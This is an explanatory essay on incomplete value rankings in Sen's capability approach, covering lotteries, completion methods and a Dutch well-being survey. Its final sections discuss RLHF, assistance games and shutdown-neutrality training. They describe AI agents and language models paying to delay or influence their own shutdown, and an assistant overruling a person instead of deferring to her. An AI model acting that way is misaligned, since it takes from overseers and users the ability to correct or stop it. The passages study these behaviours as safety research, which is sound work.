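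Personal Good is easier to reject than it looks, because a person gets no benefit from how their life might have gone. Egalitarians may reject it because it ignores whether people end up equal. It ranks a coin toss that gives one of two people slightly more than 1 and the other 0 above a toss that gives both 1 or both 0. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that concern for equality may not help here. If we leave A unchanged in Lottery 2 and slightly worsen a life in Lottery 1 instead, Lottery 2 gives Ann and Ben equal lives whichever way the coin lands, so an egalitarian has even more reason to prefer it. Rejecting Personal Good also doesn't affect the case of the toss and D, which involves only one person.

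Personal Good and negative dominance can also conflict when the ranking is complete, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. In the paper's example, each outcome adds a new group twice as large as the last. The newest group has bad lives and everyone in the earlier groups has good ones, so there is always exactly one more bad life than good. Yet each person, if they exist, has a 2/3 chance of a good life. Swapping the good and bad lives lowers this chance to 1/3 but guarantees one more good life than bad. Personal Good ranks the original lottery higher, but negative dominance rules out that ranking if the total matters. At least one of the principles must therefore have exceptions, which makes it less surprising if one of them also fails in the case of Ann and Ben.

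### Giving up independence

Someone who wants to keep both negative dominance and Sen's partial ranking can give up independence. Lederman develops a theory that does this while keeping stochastic dominance. It treats a lottery as exactly as good as its average outcome whenever all its possible outcomes are ranked against one another. He proves that these conditions are consistent with negative dominance if lives are ranked by dominance alone. The same proof covers Sen's range if each life is described by its values at r = 1/5 and r = 1/2 instead of its two functioning scores.

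This theory still recommends the bonus box, because of stochastic dominance. But it does not rank the toss between A and B against D, so a person may choose either the toss or D.

The drawback is that some mixtures become hard to understand. Mira's gamble on matchsticks is exactly as good as what she has, and so is her gamble on marbles, but a coin toss to decide between them is not. People who reject independence usually say that mixing can remove a guarantee of safety. Lederman notes that this doesn't explain Mira's case, and that such failures of independence need a new justification. He also hasn't found a simple formula for the theory, like the expected values of a multi-utility representation.

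For someone who accepts Sen's approach, the greater loss from giving up independence may be practical. Most policies have uncertain effects on several functionings at once, and their possible results are often unranked against one another. Independence lets an official rank two such policies whenever every reasonable weighting of the functionings gives the same one a higher expected value. If it were dropped, the official could no longer make many of these comparisons. That would probably matter to a government choosing between vaccination programmes, though it might not matter to Ashraf, Sen's opponent of terrorism.

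### Giving up negative dominance

Tarsney and colleagues think this is the most natural response for someone committed to incompleteness. They offer a weaker principle in its place, which says that one lottery is better than another only if, however one fills the gaps in the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The outcomes can differ depending on how the gaps are filled. They conjecture that this principle avoids the conflict in finite cases.

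A lottery can have a higher expected value than D at a given weight only if at least one of its outcomes scores higher than D at that weight. With Sen's weights, B is better than D whenever r is below 0.45, and A is better than D whenever r is above 0.275, so at every weight the toss might yield something better than D. The weaker principle therefore permits preferring the toss.

Lederman asks for more than this. He thinks anyone who prefers the toss must value some feature of it besides how good its prizes are, and he asks why reason requires that. If gaps are due to vagueness, as Broome holds, then it is definitely true that A or B is better than D, though not definite which, and the toss may be definitely better as a result. But someone who accepts Sen's assertive gaps can't give this answer, because those gaps imply that A and B are clearly not better than D. Nor can they explain the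 preference the way Personal Good explains the case of Ann and Ben, because that explanation depends on people's interests in how a lottery turns out, and nourishment and public life have no such interests.

Sen could reply that he judges every comparison by whether the reasonable weights agree, and that the toss ranks above D on all of them. But it does so for opposite reasons. Someone who sets r at 1/5 hopes for B and considers A worse than D, while someone who sets r at 1/2 hopes for A and considers B worse than D, so one of them will always wish they had taken D once the coin has landed. If the weights belong to different people, each has accepted a fair chance of a good result by their own standards, so their agreement seems to be some reason to choose the toss. It is less clear that agreement gives a person reason to prefer the toss when the weights are all considerations in that person's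 mind and none is correct.

The other drawback is that Sen's rule permits D when A and B are both available, but not when the alternative is a coin toss between them. Levi's rule avoids this by excluding D in both cases, though it still permits D when only A or only B is the alternative.

### Giving up incompleteness

If every pair of lives is ranked, the toss between A and B can't be better than D unless A or B is. At r = 0.4, for example, A is worth 2.6, B 2.4 and D 2.35, so A and B are both better than D, and so is the toss, at 2.5. Independence, negative dominance and Personal Good can then all hold, at least in finite cases.

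But this lets principles about gambling settle how two lives compare when no gamble is involved. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem backwards, since the question of whether an artist's life is better than a banker's seems to come before any theory of lotteries. They also mention results about infinite populations, where, under fairly weak assumptions, no complete ranking can be described in finitely many words.

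Someone who accepts Sen's reasons for leaving A and B unranked would face a further problem. The conclusion of the dominance argument is that some complete ranking is correct, but the argument doesn't help them find it.

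## Filling the gaps: how it is done, why, and what is lost

Officials often want a complete ranking, whether or not anyone has shown that one is correct. A ministry with money for one programme may have to choose between giving people a life like A = (4, 1) and one like B = (1, 2), and an office that gives priority to the worst-off has to identify them. A completion is any procedure that fills the gaps in a ranking so that it orders every pair, or the ranking that results.

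### Why anyone would complete a ranking

According to Alkire, a 2009 commission that Sen led with the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi held that measuring quality of life takes many indicators, but acknowledged "strong demands to develop a single scalar measure" (one number). Adler and Decancq's *Well-Being Measurement* (2021) describes a standard method of evaluating policies that gives each person a number for their well-being under each policy and then combines the numbers. This method can't be used if some lives have no number. The alternative is a dashboard, which lists each indicator separately and leaves the balancing to whoever makes the decision. But a dashboard doesn't show whether the same people do badly on several indicators, which anyone looking for the worst-off needs to know.

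A single weight also makes decisions easier to check. An official who gives one town A instead of B acts as if r were at least 1/3. If the official then gives the next town B instead of A at the same cost, only r = 1/3 justifies both decisions. If the official had to publish a weight, residents could point out any inconsistency and argue about the weight itself. Using a single weight also stops a person from giving up B+ = (1, 2.1) for A and then A for B.

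People already accept imperfect weights in gross domestic product, which adds up very different goods by weighting them by price. Some services, such as childcare at home, have no price, and prices can misstate what things are worth to society, for example when production damages the environment. Economists know about these faults and try to correct them. Alkire suggests that weights for capabilities could improve in the same gradual way.

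Sen can accept most of this. In a passage that Alkire quotes, he asks for a reasoned consensus on weights, "or at least on a range of weights", and an official can publish a range as easily as a single number. The case of the two towns is harder for him, because his rule permits either decision in each town. But the residents complain that the official treated like cases differently. A common procedure for such cases, such as a local vote, would answer that complaint without requiring anyone to claim that A is better than B.

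### Treating gaps as ties

The simplest way to complete a ranking is to count every unranked pair as equally good. This seems modest, because it puts neither option ahead, and Theorem 5.4 of Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* appears to support it. The theorem uses a new ranking, in which x is at least as good as y whenever y is not better than x in the old one. The new ranking covers every pair, since two options can't each be better than the other. An option is optimal in the new ranking exactly when it is maximal in the old one, so a person who follows Sen's rule chooses as if picking optimal options from a complete ranking.

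But no utility function can represent this ranking. A was unranked against both B and B+, so it now ties with both, while B+ is still better than B. The function would have to give A the same number as both B and B+, which would make B and B+ equal, but it would also have to give B+ a higher number than B.

An agent that acted on these ties could lose money. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) describe a money pump in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* for an agent that will trade what it has for anything at least as good. If it started with B+, it would trade it for A, trade A for B, and then pay to get B+ back.

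Some ties are harmless, such as the one between A and B when r is exactly 1/3. *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part* (2011) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for completing a ranking with a chosen set of ties. Tying A with both B and B+, for example, doesn't work because it creates a cycle that includes a "better than" relation.

Sen warns that the ranking in his theorem is a device for reproducing a person's choices, not the person's own preference. It ranks the destruction of Nineveh as exactly as bad as a thousand deaths, a definite judgment that Ashraf, the opponent of terrorism, never made. Experimental evidence also indicates that people treat being indifferent and being undecided as distinct. This evidence comes from an experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), which let people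 choose several options from each menu and penalized inconsistent choices.

### Choosing or averaging the weights

A single weight avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it. According to Adler and Decancq, the capability approach has no ready-made theory for doing so. Many indices take a simple average of the scores. Others use statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which sets the weights according to how the scores vary together. But how much a functioning varies is a poor guide to how much it matters. If everyone in a country were equally malnourished, nourishment wouldn't vary. Evaluators can also use their own weights. The Better Life Index of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lets visitors to its website choose weights for eleven aspects of life.

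When people agree on a range, its midpoint looks like a fair compromise. The midpoint of Sen's range is 0.35, which ranks A above B but below B+, although B+ has only 0.1 more public life than B.

But the midpoint depends on how people express the weights. Instead of r, they could just as well use the weight of public life relative to nourishment, which runs from 2 to 5, or nourishment's share of the total weight, which runs from 1/6 to 1/3. All three describe the same range, but their midpoints correspond to different values of r.

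| Quantity averaged | Range | Midpoint | Equivalent r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishment relative to public life | 1/5 to 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | A is better |
| Public life relative to nourishment | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 0.286 | B is better |
| Nourishment's share of the total | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.333 | A and B tie |

So people who agree on the range, and agree to take a middle value, can still reach any of the three verdicts. Averaging the four weights in Sen's example (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5) gives an r of about 0.32, which puts B ahead again. Treating the correct weight as unknown doesn't solve the problem, because spreading confidence evenly over r means spreading it unevenly over 1/r.

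### Theorems that guarantee a completion

An incomplete ranking can be completed without anyone choosing a weight. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive ranking by "better than" can be extended to a complete one. A transitive ranking by "at least as good as" can also be extended to a complete and transitive one that keeps all of its comparisons. Zeller and Stevens (2025) give a computer-checked proof in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, based on the one on Wikipedia.

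The proof begins by filling a single gap. Putting A above B requires putting everything at least as good as A above everything at most as good as B, or the ranking will stop being transitive. This puts A+ = (4.1, 1) above B but leaves A and B+ unranked, so the next step is to fill that gap. With finitely many options, the process eventually ends. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) points out that with infinitely many, the theorem shows that a completion exists but not how to construct it.

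Suzumura later showed that the original ranking need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a "better than". No weaker condition is enough, because a transitive completion of a ranking with such a cycle would make some option better than itself.

In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) gives an example of a ranking that meets Suzumura's condition but isn't transitive. A teacher has only a range of possible scores for each student, and counts two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is ahead of Bob in maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each ahead in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked because they are level in both subjects. Every completion must put Ann above Carol, because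 Ann is above Bob and Bob is equal to Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may draw this conclusion but doesn't have to. If he is right, a person can reasonably leave a gap open even when there is only one way to fill it.

A transitive ranking with gaps can always be completed in several ways. *Time functions as utilities* (2009) sets out a theorem that such a ranking consists of exactly the comparisons that all its completions share. So if every completion puts A above B, A is already above B in the original ranking.

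Some of these completions are hard to justify because they match nobody's weights, even though they respect everything that people agree on. The lives A, A+, B and B+ have six completions without ties, and five of them each match some weight r between 1/5 and 1/2. The sixth ranks the lives A+, B+, B, A from best to worst. It keeps A+ above A and B+ above B, as everyone wants, but no weight produces it, because A+ is better than B+ only if r is above about 0.355, and B is better than A only if r is below 1/3.

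An expected-utility maximizer also needs a ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence and continuity, and these theorems guarantee neither. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem* treats the existence of a continuous completion as a separate problem with its own conditions. None of these results is needed to complete Sen's ranking of lives, because any weight in the range gives a completion with all the required properties. The difficulty is choosing among the many completions, since the theorems show that one exists but give no reason to prefer any of them.

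### Giving one functioning absolute priority

Some people would rather not trade functionings against each other. They could rank lives by nourishment and use public life only to break ties. This ranking orders every pair of lives and respects dominance. It puts A first, then D = (2, 1.55), then B, then C = (1, 1).

However, putting one capability first contradicts comparisons that Sen's method supports. Everyone in his dispute about weights agrees that (1, 2) is better than (2, 1), but putting nourishment first ranks (2, 1) higher. Putting public life first ranks (1, 2) above (5, 1.9), even though (5, 1.9) is worth more at every weight in the range.

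Absolute priority also violates continuity. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by their average nourishment and uses average public life to break ties. B is then better than C, and C is better than the life (0.99, 2). A lottery between B and (0.99, 2) has an average nourishment below 1 however small the chance of the worse life, so it is worse than C. No mixture of the two is therefore exactly as good as C. The traveller who would accept no risk of death to reach Cardiff has preferences with the same pattern, which no ordinary utility function can represent.

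A temporary priority is easier to defend, since food may well come before everything else in a famine. But the reason for it weakens as people get enough to eat. A utility function can reflect this by giving the first units of nourishment far more weight than later ones, with the weight falling gradually.

### Making people choose

An official might prefer to ask people which life they would choose and infer a complete ranking from their answers. Bradley objects that complete answers don't show that people's preferences are complete. If someone takes a banana when an apple is available, their preferences evidently permitted the banana but may have permitted the apple too.

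Forced answers are also less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank gambles for money. About 40% left some gambles unranked, though not often. The gaps were about as common among people with precise beliefs about the chances as among people with imprecise ones, which suggests that the gaps came from people's tastes. When people were made to choose, they contradicted themselves more and reversed their preferences more often.

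Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found a similar pattern with real goods. They forced one group to choose and let another group defer the choice at a small cost. The choices the second group did make were generally more consistent than the first group's.

Arbitrary picking would produce this result. Someone may choose A over B+ one day and B over A the next, and Sen's rule permits both. But an analyst who assumes a single weight will infer from the first choice that r is above about 0.367 and from the second that it is below 1/3. The analyst must then call the person inconsistent, or fit a weight to the choices and treat whatever doesn't fit as error.

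The answers may also depend on how someone asks the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses an experiment in which one group chose between options that differed in pollution and in another respect, while another group stated the value that would make two options equally good (a matching task). The two methods should reveal the same preferences, but pollution, the more prominent consideration, carried more weight when people chose. Each method yields a complete ranking, but part of what it adds to people's preferences comes from the method itself. This is a concern wherever forced choices are used as data, including in training AI systems.

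### Finding the worst-off among 2,050 Dutch adults

The best evidence of how much the choice of completion matters comes from a survey in the Netherlands. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) let people say they couldn't rank two lives, then compared ways of turning their answers into a complete ranking.

They described each life by its monthly income and by scores for health and social relations. They measured well-being by equivalent income, which is the income at which a life with perfect health and social relations would be exactly as good, by the person's own ranking, as their actual life. Like Fleurbaey's fairness approach, this measure uses a common reference to compare people.

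Suppose a woman has €1,600 a month. The survey first asks her to choose between her own life and an imaginary life with perfect scores but half her income, €800. If she prefers the imaginary life, her equivalent income is below €800, and the next question offers €400. If she now prefers her own life, her equivalent income is above €400, and the next question offers €600. The questions continue for up to ten rounds, or until she answers "I don't know". If she says this at €600, Burone and Decancq record her equivalent income as a range from €400 to €800.

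Twenty-six percent of respondents gave this answer at least once. They took longer to give it than people took to choose one of the lives, which suggests they were thinking and not just avoiding the question. The answer was more common among people in poor health, for whom a life in perfect health is harder to compare with their own. It was also more common among people who found the questions unclear, so some answers may reflect confusion.

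To turn a range into a single number, Burone and Decancq propose four conditions:

- Two people with the same range are equally well off.
- If both ends of one person's range are at least as high as another's, that person is at least as well off.
- A higher upper end makes up for a lower lower end when α times the rise equals 1 − α times the fall. Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that is the same for everyone.
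- If the two ends coincide, the person's well-being is equal to that income.

They prove that a measure meets all four conditions if and only if it has the form

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end.

The woman's well-being is €400 if α is 0, €600 if α is 1/2, and €800 if α is 1. A man whose equivalent income is exactly €500 is better off than she is if α is below 1/4, and worse off if it is above. The conditions don't determine α, and Burone and Decancq conclude that there is no neutral choice.

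The proof depends mostly on the condition that mentions α, because that condition already contains the formula's straight-line trade-off. Burone and Decancq present this as a deliberate simplification. Without that condition, many other measures are possible. For example, the square root of the product of the two ends meets the other three conditions and gives the woman about €566. So whoever completes the ranking has even more to decide than the formula suggests, which strengthens the conclusion that no choice is neutral.

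The table shows what happens to the worst-off tenth of the sample and to inequality in the whole sample as α changes. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| α | Worst-off tenth: answered "I don't know" | Worst-off tenth: average monthly income | Gini coefficient, whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | €1,606 | 39.8 |
| 0.25 | 46% | €1,237 | 37.4 |
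| 0.5 | 32% | €1,111 | 35.7 |
| 0.75 | 27% | €1,097 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 20% | €1,075 | 34.6 |

Only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth when α is 0 are still there when α is 1. About 11% of them move all the way to the top tenth. (Burone and Decancq give the overlap as 45% in one passage, but their full breakdown supports 42%.)

Setting α at 0 gives priority to anyone who might be badly off, so most of the people it selects are there because their ranges are wide. Their average income is not far below the €1,798 average for the whole sample. They displace people with lower incomes whose low well-being the survey measured precisely.

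Some of this effect arises because the questions stop once a person answers "I don't know". A person who gives this answer in the first round gets a range from zero to their full income. They could probably have said that living on €10 a month would be worse than their present life, but they were never asked. About 5% of respondents, or roughly 100 people, gave this answer in the first round, and with α at 0 all of them have a well-being of zero. They could make up almost half of the 205 people in the bottom tenth. Burone and Decancq recognize that their ranges may be wider than the true gaps. Asking more questions to locate each end of the gap would probably reduce the differences between the methods.

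The first question also always offers half of the person's income, which may pull later answers towards that amount. Burone and Decancq take no position on whether people were unable to rank the lives in principle, which Sen calls assertive incompleteness, or had not finished thinking, which he calls tentative. The gaps are also in individuals' own rankings, whereas Sen's range of weights may come from disagreement between people. The 26% figure therefore doesn't show how often his approach would leave two lives unranked.

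### What ranges can recover

Burone and Decancq also measure how many pairs of people can be ranked without choosing α. If one person's range is at least as high as another's at both ends, and higher at one of them, that person is better off at every α strictly between 0 and 1. This rule ranks about 88% of pairs, but who falls in the bottom tenth still depends heavily on α. Similarly, the development indices rank most pairs of countries but few of those with similar scores.

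A government could respond by giving priority to people among the worst-off at both ends. It would reach fewer people, but nobody could say that its choice of α had selected them. Burone and Decancq also suggest agreeing on a narrower range for α, such as 1/4 to 1/2. This is Sen's intersection approach again, with α in place of the weights. That range would be just narrow enough to rank the woman above the man, because they tie when α is 1/4 and she is ahead at every higher value. Burone and Decancq also mention that people might learn to answer "I don't know" if a rule gives priority to wide ranges.

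Ranges are most useful for telling a clash of values from a near-tie. At r = 0.35, B and the life (4, 0.95) are both worth 2.35, just behind A at 2.4. A dominates (4, 0.95) and leads it by 0.05 at every weight, but its lead over B runs from −0.4 at r = 1/5 to 0.5 at r = 1/2. Choosing (4, 0.95) over A would be a small mistake whatever the weight, while choosing B over A would be a large gain by some people's standards and a large loss by others'. Someone who sees only the scores at r = 0.35 will miss this difference, but publishing the lowest and highest lead next to each score would make it obvious.

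Ranges also help to reveal value choices that a single number hides. A reader who sees only a Gini coefficient of 39.8 has no reason to suspect that the same survey answers could give 34.6. Publishing α would show that someone made a choice, and publishing both results would show how much it mattered. But a range still depends on value choices, because somebody has to decide where it ends. If r could be as low as 0.1, for example, D would no longer be better than C+ = (1, 1.7), and people who care very little about nourishment would have to explain why their weight should count.

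Reporting a range cannot bring back the options that a completion rules out. Once r is set at 0.35, a maximizer must choose A, although Sen's rule also permits B. The maximizer must also give up D, but Levi's rule excludes D anyway. Losing B may not matter much in a single decision, because anyone choosing between A and B has to give one up. It matters more when one ranking governs many people's lives. If a ministry sets r at 0.35 and provides A for everyone, people with good reason to choose B never get the chance. An adviser can avoid this by reporting that A and B are both maximal and leaving the choice to the person who will live with it.

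## What an AI system can do with an incomplete ranking

An AI assistant could tell someone that A and B are both maximal and leave the choice to them. To do this, it would need to know which lives that person leaves unranked. The usual way of training language models doesn't record this, because it makes people choose one option over another.

### How training turns choices into a complete ranking

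Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides into three stages. Human annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get a high predicted reward.

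As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each record usually consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward model typically gives each answer a single number, and the Bradley–Terry model converts these numbers into probabilities. If R(y) is the reward of answer y, then

probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Ranking answers by reward therefore orders every pair, even pairs the annotators would not rank. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that standard models of preference, including those behind RLHF, usually assume that each person has a complete ordering of all outcomes.

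A reward model can turn gaps in a ranking into mild preferences, as the running example shows. Suppose annotators split evenly between A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 2), and also between A and B+ = (1, 2.1), but all of them choose B+ over B. No set of rewards fits these choices exactly, because A would need the same reward as both B and B+. If there are equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit puts A's reward halfway between the other two. The reward model then predicts that people will choose B+ over A 68% of the time, A over B 68% of the time, and B+ over B only 82% of the time, even though B+ is an obvious improvement on B.

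*Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions other kinds of data (rankings of several answers, numerical ratings and written critiques), but none of these has a standard entry for "cannot say". A button for ties wouldn't be enough, since A would then tie with both B and B+. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, say that the data used to align AI systems generally don't let people report that two answers are incomparable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that the field doesn't yet have tools to tell whether an annotator's response reflects a stable preference, a weak one or none at all.

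Researchers often treat inconsistent choices as a fact about the annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common model that gives each annotator a "rationality parameter". An annotator who picks arbitrarily between A and B, as Sen's rule permits, will get a low value. If the parameter is the same for every comparison, the model will also predict that she chooses inconsistently between B+ and B, which she never does.

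### How forced choices make a rational person look erratic

Benavoli and colleagues show how this can affect an AI assistant meant to serve the person making the choices. They use a model called an assistance game, in which the assistant proposes a change to the status quo. It can make the change immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the change or switches the assistant off. The assistant aims to maximize the person's utility, which it must learn from her earlier choices.

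Suppose first that the person has a single utility function. If she always chooses what she values more, an assistant that is uncertain of her utilities does best to defer, because she knows something that it doesn't. An assistant that is certain of her utilities gains nothing by deferring. If she sometimes chooses the worse option by mistake, that assistant does better by acting on its own estimate.

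Forced choices can make a person who never makes such mistakes look as if she does. In the running example, the argument goes as follows:

1. She has two utility functions, which value lives at r = 1/5 and r = 1/2. They disagree about A and B, but she has to choose one anyway.
2. She combines the two functions, using a slightly different mixture each time. This amounts to drawing a fresh weight r for each choice. Suppose her draws average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.03.
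3. She chooses A whenever the draw is above 1/3, which happens about 71% of the time, and B otherwise.
4. An assistant that assumes a single utility function concludes that she values A at 2.4 and B at 2.35, and sometimes chooses B by mistake.
5. Suppose she has B and the assistant is certain of these values. Giving her A immediately is worth 2.4, while deferring is worth 0.71 × 2.4 + 0.29 × 2.35, or about 2.386. So the assistant doesn't defer.

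The difference is tiny, but an expected-utility maximizer acts on any difference. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result for a person whose mixtures vary only a little around an intended average. They also simulated the game 1,000 times with a single utility function and 30 noisy choices per simulation. An assistant that used only its best estimate never deferred, while assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

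Recording gaps is therefore only one possible remedy. An assistant that is uncertain enough about her utilities may still defer to her even if she seems erratic. It could also look at where her choices vary. In this model, they vary most when her two utility functions disagree strongly, and not at all when one option has the same lead on both, as B+ has over B. With enough repeated choices, an assistant might be able to infer a gap from this pattern, although a single rationality score for each person would obscure it.

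### Letting people choose both

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people choose more than one option. Their example is a simulated person with two hidden utility functions. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on them, and another scores 7.25 and 1.79, so she chooses the first. When she is offered the first and a third that scores 9.1 and 8.88, she chooses both, because each scores higher on one function. From 100 choices of this kind, their method recovered the order in which each utility function ranks the options, but not a scale that would justify averaging the two functions.

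With an incomplete ranking, the assistance game needs a payoff for each utility function, and one action beats another only by dominating it. Under the game's assumptions, the person keeps the status quo unless a change is better.

| Person and assistant | Deferring, with one utility function | Deferring, with several |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes; it is certain | As good as the best alternative | Undominated |
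| She makes mistakes; it is certain | Never optimal | Always dominated |
| She makes no mistakes; it is uncertain | Always optimal | Undominated |
| She makes mistakes; it is uncertain | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Suppose again that she has B and the assistant proposes A. If it defers, she keeps B, which is worth more at r = 1/5. If it acts, she gets A, which is worth more at r = 1/2. Neither action dominates the other, so the assistant no longer has a reason to overrule her.

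But the assistant has no reason to defer to her either. Sen's rule permits both actions, so the assistant could still give A to someone who would have kept B. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant takes no action when its options are incomparable, and they expect it to defer more often because learning several utility functions is difficult, but neither claim follows from the theorem. A designer who wants the assistant to defer has to add a second rule, such as never making a change unless the person would consider it better.

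Such a rule matters even more when the assistant is uncertain. Suppose she has D = (2, 1.55), and the proposed change will give her either A or B. She knows which, but the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. If it asked, she would refuse, because neither A nor B is better than D. But an even chance of A or B has a higher average value than D at every weight. If the assistant compares these averages, acting dominates deferring, which contradicts the third row of the table. The result in that row seems to hold only if the assistant considers each possibility separately. This is the lottery that beats D although neither of its outcomes does, but here someone who knows the outcome can refuse it.

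The theorem also depends on the simplifying assumptions that the person answers honestly and that the assistant cares only about her utility. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if she and the assistant have different beliefs about the world.

### Learning with several rewards

Reinforcement learning can use a list of rewards instead of a single number. Each policy, a rule for how the agent acts, then has several expected rewards. Developers can keep every undominated policy, or they can choose weights for the rewards and train one policy to maximize the weighted sum.

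Suppose three policies lead to lives A, B and D, and the two rewards are their values at r = 1/5 and r = 1/2. All three policies are undominated. Adding the rewards with equal weights has the same effect as setting r to 0.35, so only A remains. Trying every set of weights would find A and B but never D, as Levi's rule does.

Benavoli and colleagues also discuss a rule that keeps an option if it is best on at least one of the utility functions. This rule can exclude compromises that Levi would allow. For example, a version of D with a public-life score of 1.7 is best only at weights near the middle of the range. An assistant that applied this rule after learning only the two extreme functions would never offer that version, so its designer would also have to include mixtures of the two functions.

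If policies can randomize, keeping the undominated policies gives much the same result as trying every set of weights, just as Sen's and Levi's rules agree when randomizing is allowed. Randomizing is easy to accept when the agent makes the same small decision thousands of times and its user experiences something close to the average. It is harder to accept when the agent makes a single decision about how someone will live, since that person gets either A or B rather than the average.

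If the rewards represent different groups of people, the developer also has to identify the groups. Suppose half the annotators use r = 1/5 and rank the lives B, D, A, while the other half use r = 1/2 and rank them A, D, B. The annotators then split evenly on each pair, just as they would if everyone chose at random. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three lives the same reward, although nobody puts D first.

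*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. In this example, such rankings would show two groups with opposite views. The paper mentions methods that model a mixture of annotator types, which a developer could use to learn a separate reward for each group.

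Keeping all the undominated policies preserves more of what people value, but the number of policies can become unmanageable, because each additional reward gives a policy another way to avoid being dominated. Someone also still has to choose among them. Combining the rewards into a weighted sum avoids both problems, but it applies the developer's weights to every user. A compromise would be to train policies for a range of weights and let each user choose one.

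### Agents trained not to rank some outcomes

The gaps discussed so far come from people's values, but Elliott Thornley, who devised the rule about refused options, wants developers to create gaps deliberately so that AI agents won't resist being shut down. A trajectory is a possible run of an agent from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

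Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. If a short and a long trajectory were tied, a slight improvement to the long one would give the agent a reason to delay shutdown, but no improvement does so when the two are unranked in his sense.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths of time before shutdown would not resist shutdown half the time, because resistance usually uses up resources and only changes the probability of each length. Under some further conditions, his agents maximize expected utility while ignoring how their actions affect those probabilities.

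For example, suppose an agent collects 4 coins if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, and the two are equally likely. It can pay one coin to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary maximizer expects 7 coins if it doesn't pay and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 if it does, so it pays. Thornley's agent compares the results separately for each shutdown time. Paying would leave it with 3 coins instead of 4 if it shuts down early and 9 instead of 10 if it shuts down late, so it doesn't pay. With this gap in its ranking, the agent acts like a maximizer that believes it can't influence when it will shut down.

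A large enough improvement to A would close Sen's gap by putting A ahead of B at every reasonable weight, but the agent in Thornley's proposal leaves a trajectory with one coin unranked against a longer one with a million. It does so because its designers want it to, even if there are sufficient reasons to judge one trajectory better.

### What the training experiments found

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, researchers create such gaps by putting an agent through a series of short games and reducing its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen in that series. The agent can't tell which game in the series it is playing, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose randomly between lengths and then collect as much reward as possible within the chosen length.

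Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the tests. An agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. The researchers use two scores:

- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length.
- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

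Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more advanced agents and to language models. An early version of their paper included a test in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

The researchers later found that some of their language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. In October 2026 they replaced these results with new experiments on four language models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b), in which they randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. According to the updated summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, the trained models were neutral and useful in contexts they had not encountered in training. The grid agents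 scored 11% or 17% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents in new tests, depending on the training algorithm.

Thorstad's main objection is that this usefulness score leaves out an important loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 10 in a long one:

| Agent | Chance of the long game | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximizer | 100% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
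| Neutral agent | 50% | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both agents collect every coin available in the game they choose, so both get the maximum usefulness score, but the neutral agent collects barely half as many coins. If the long game had more coins, the loss would be larger. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax", since there are often good reasons for an agent to keep working. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their score differs from ordinary usefulness.

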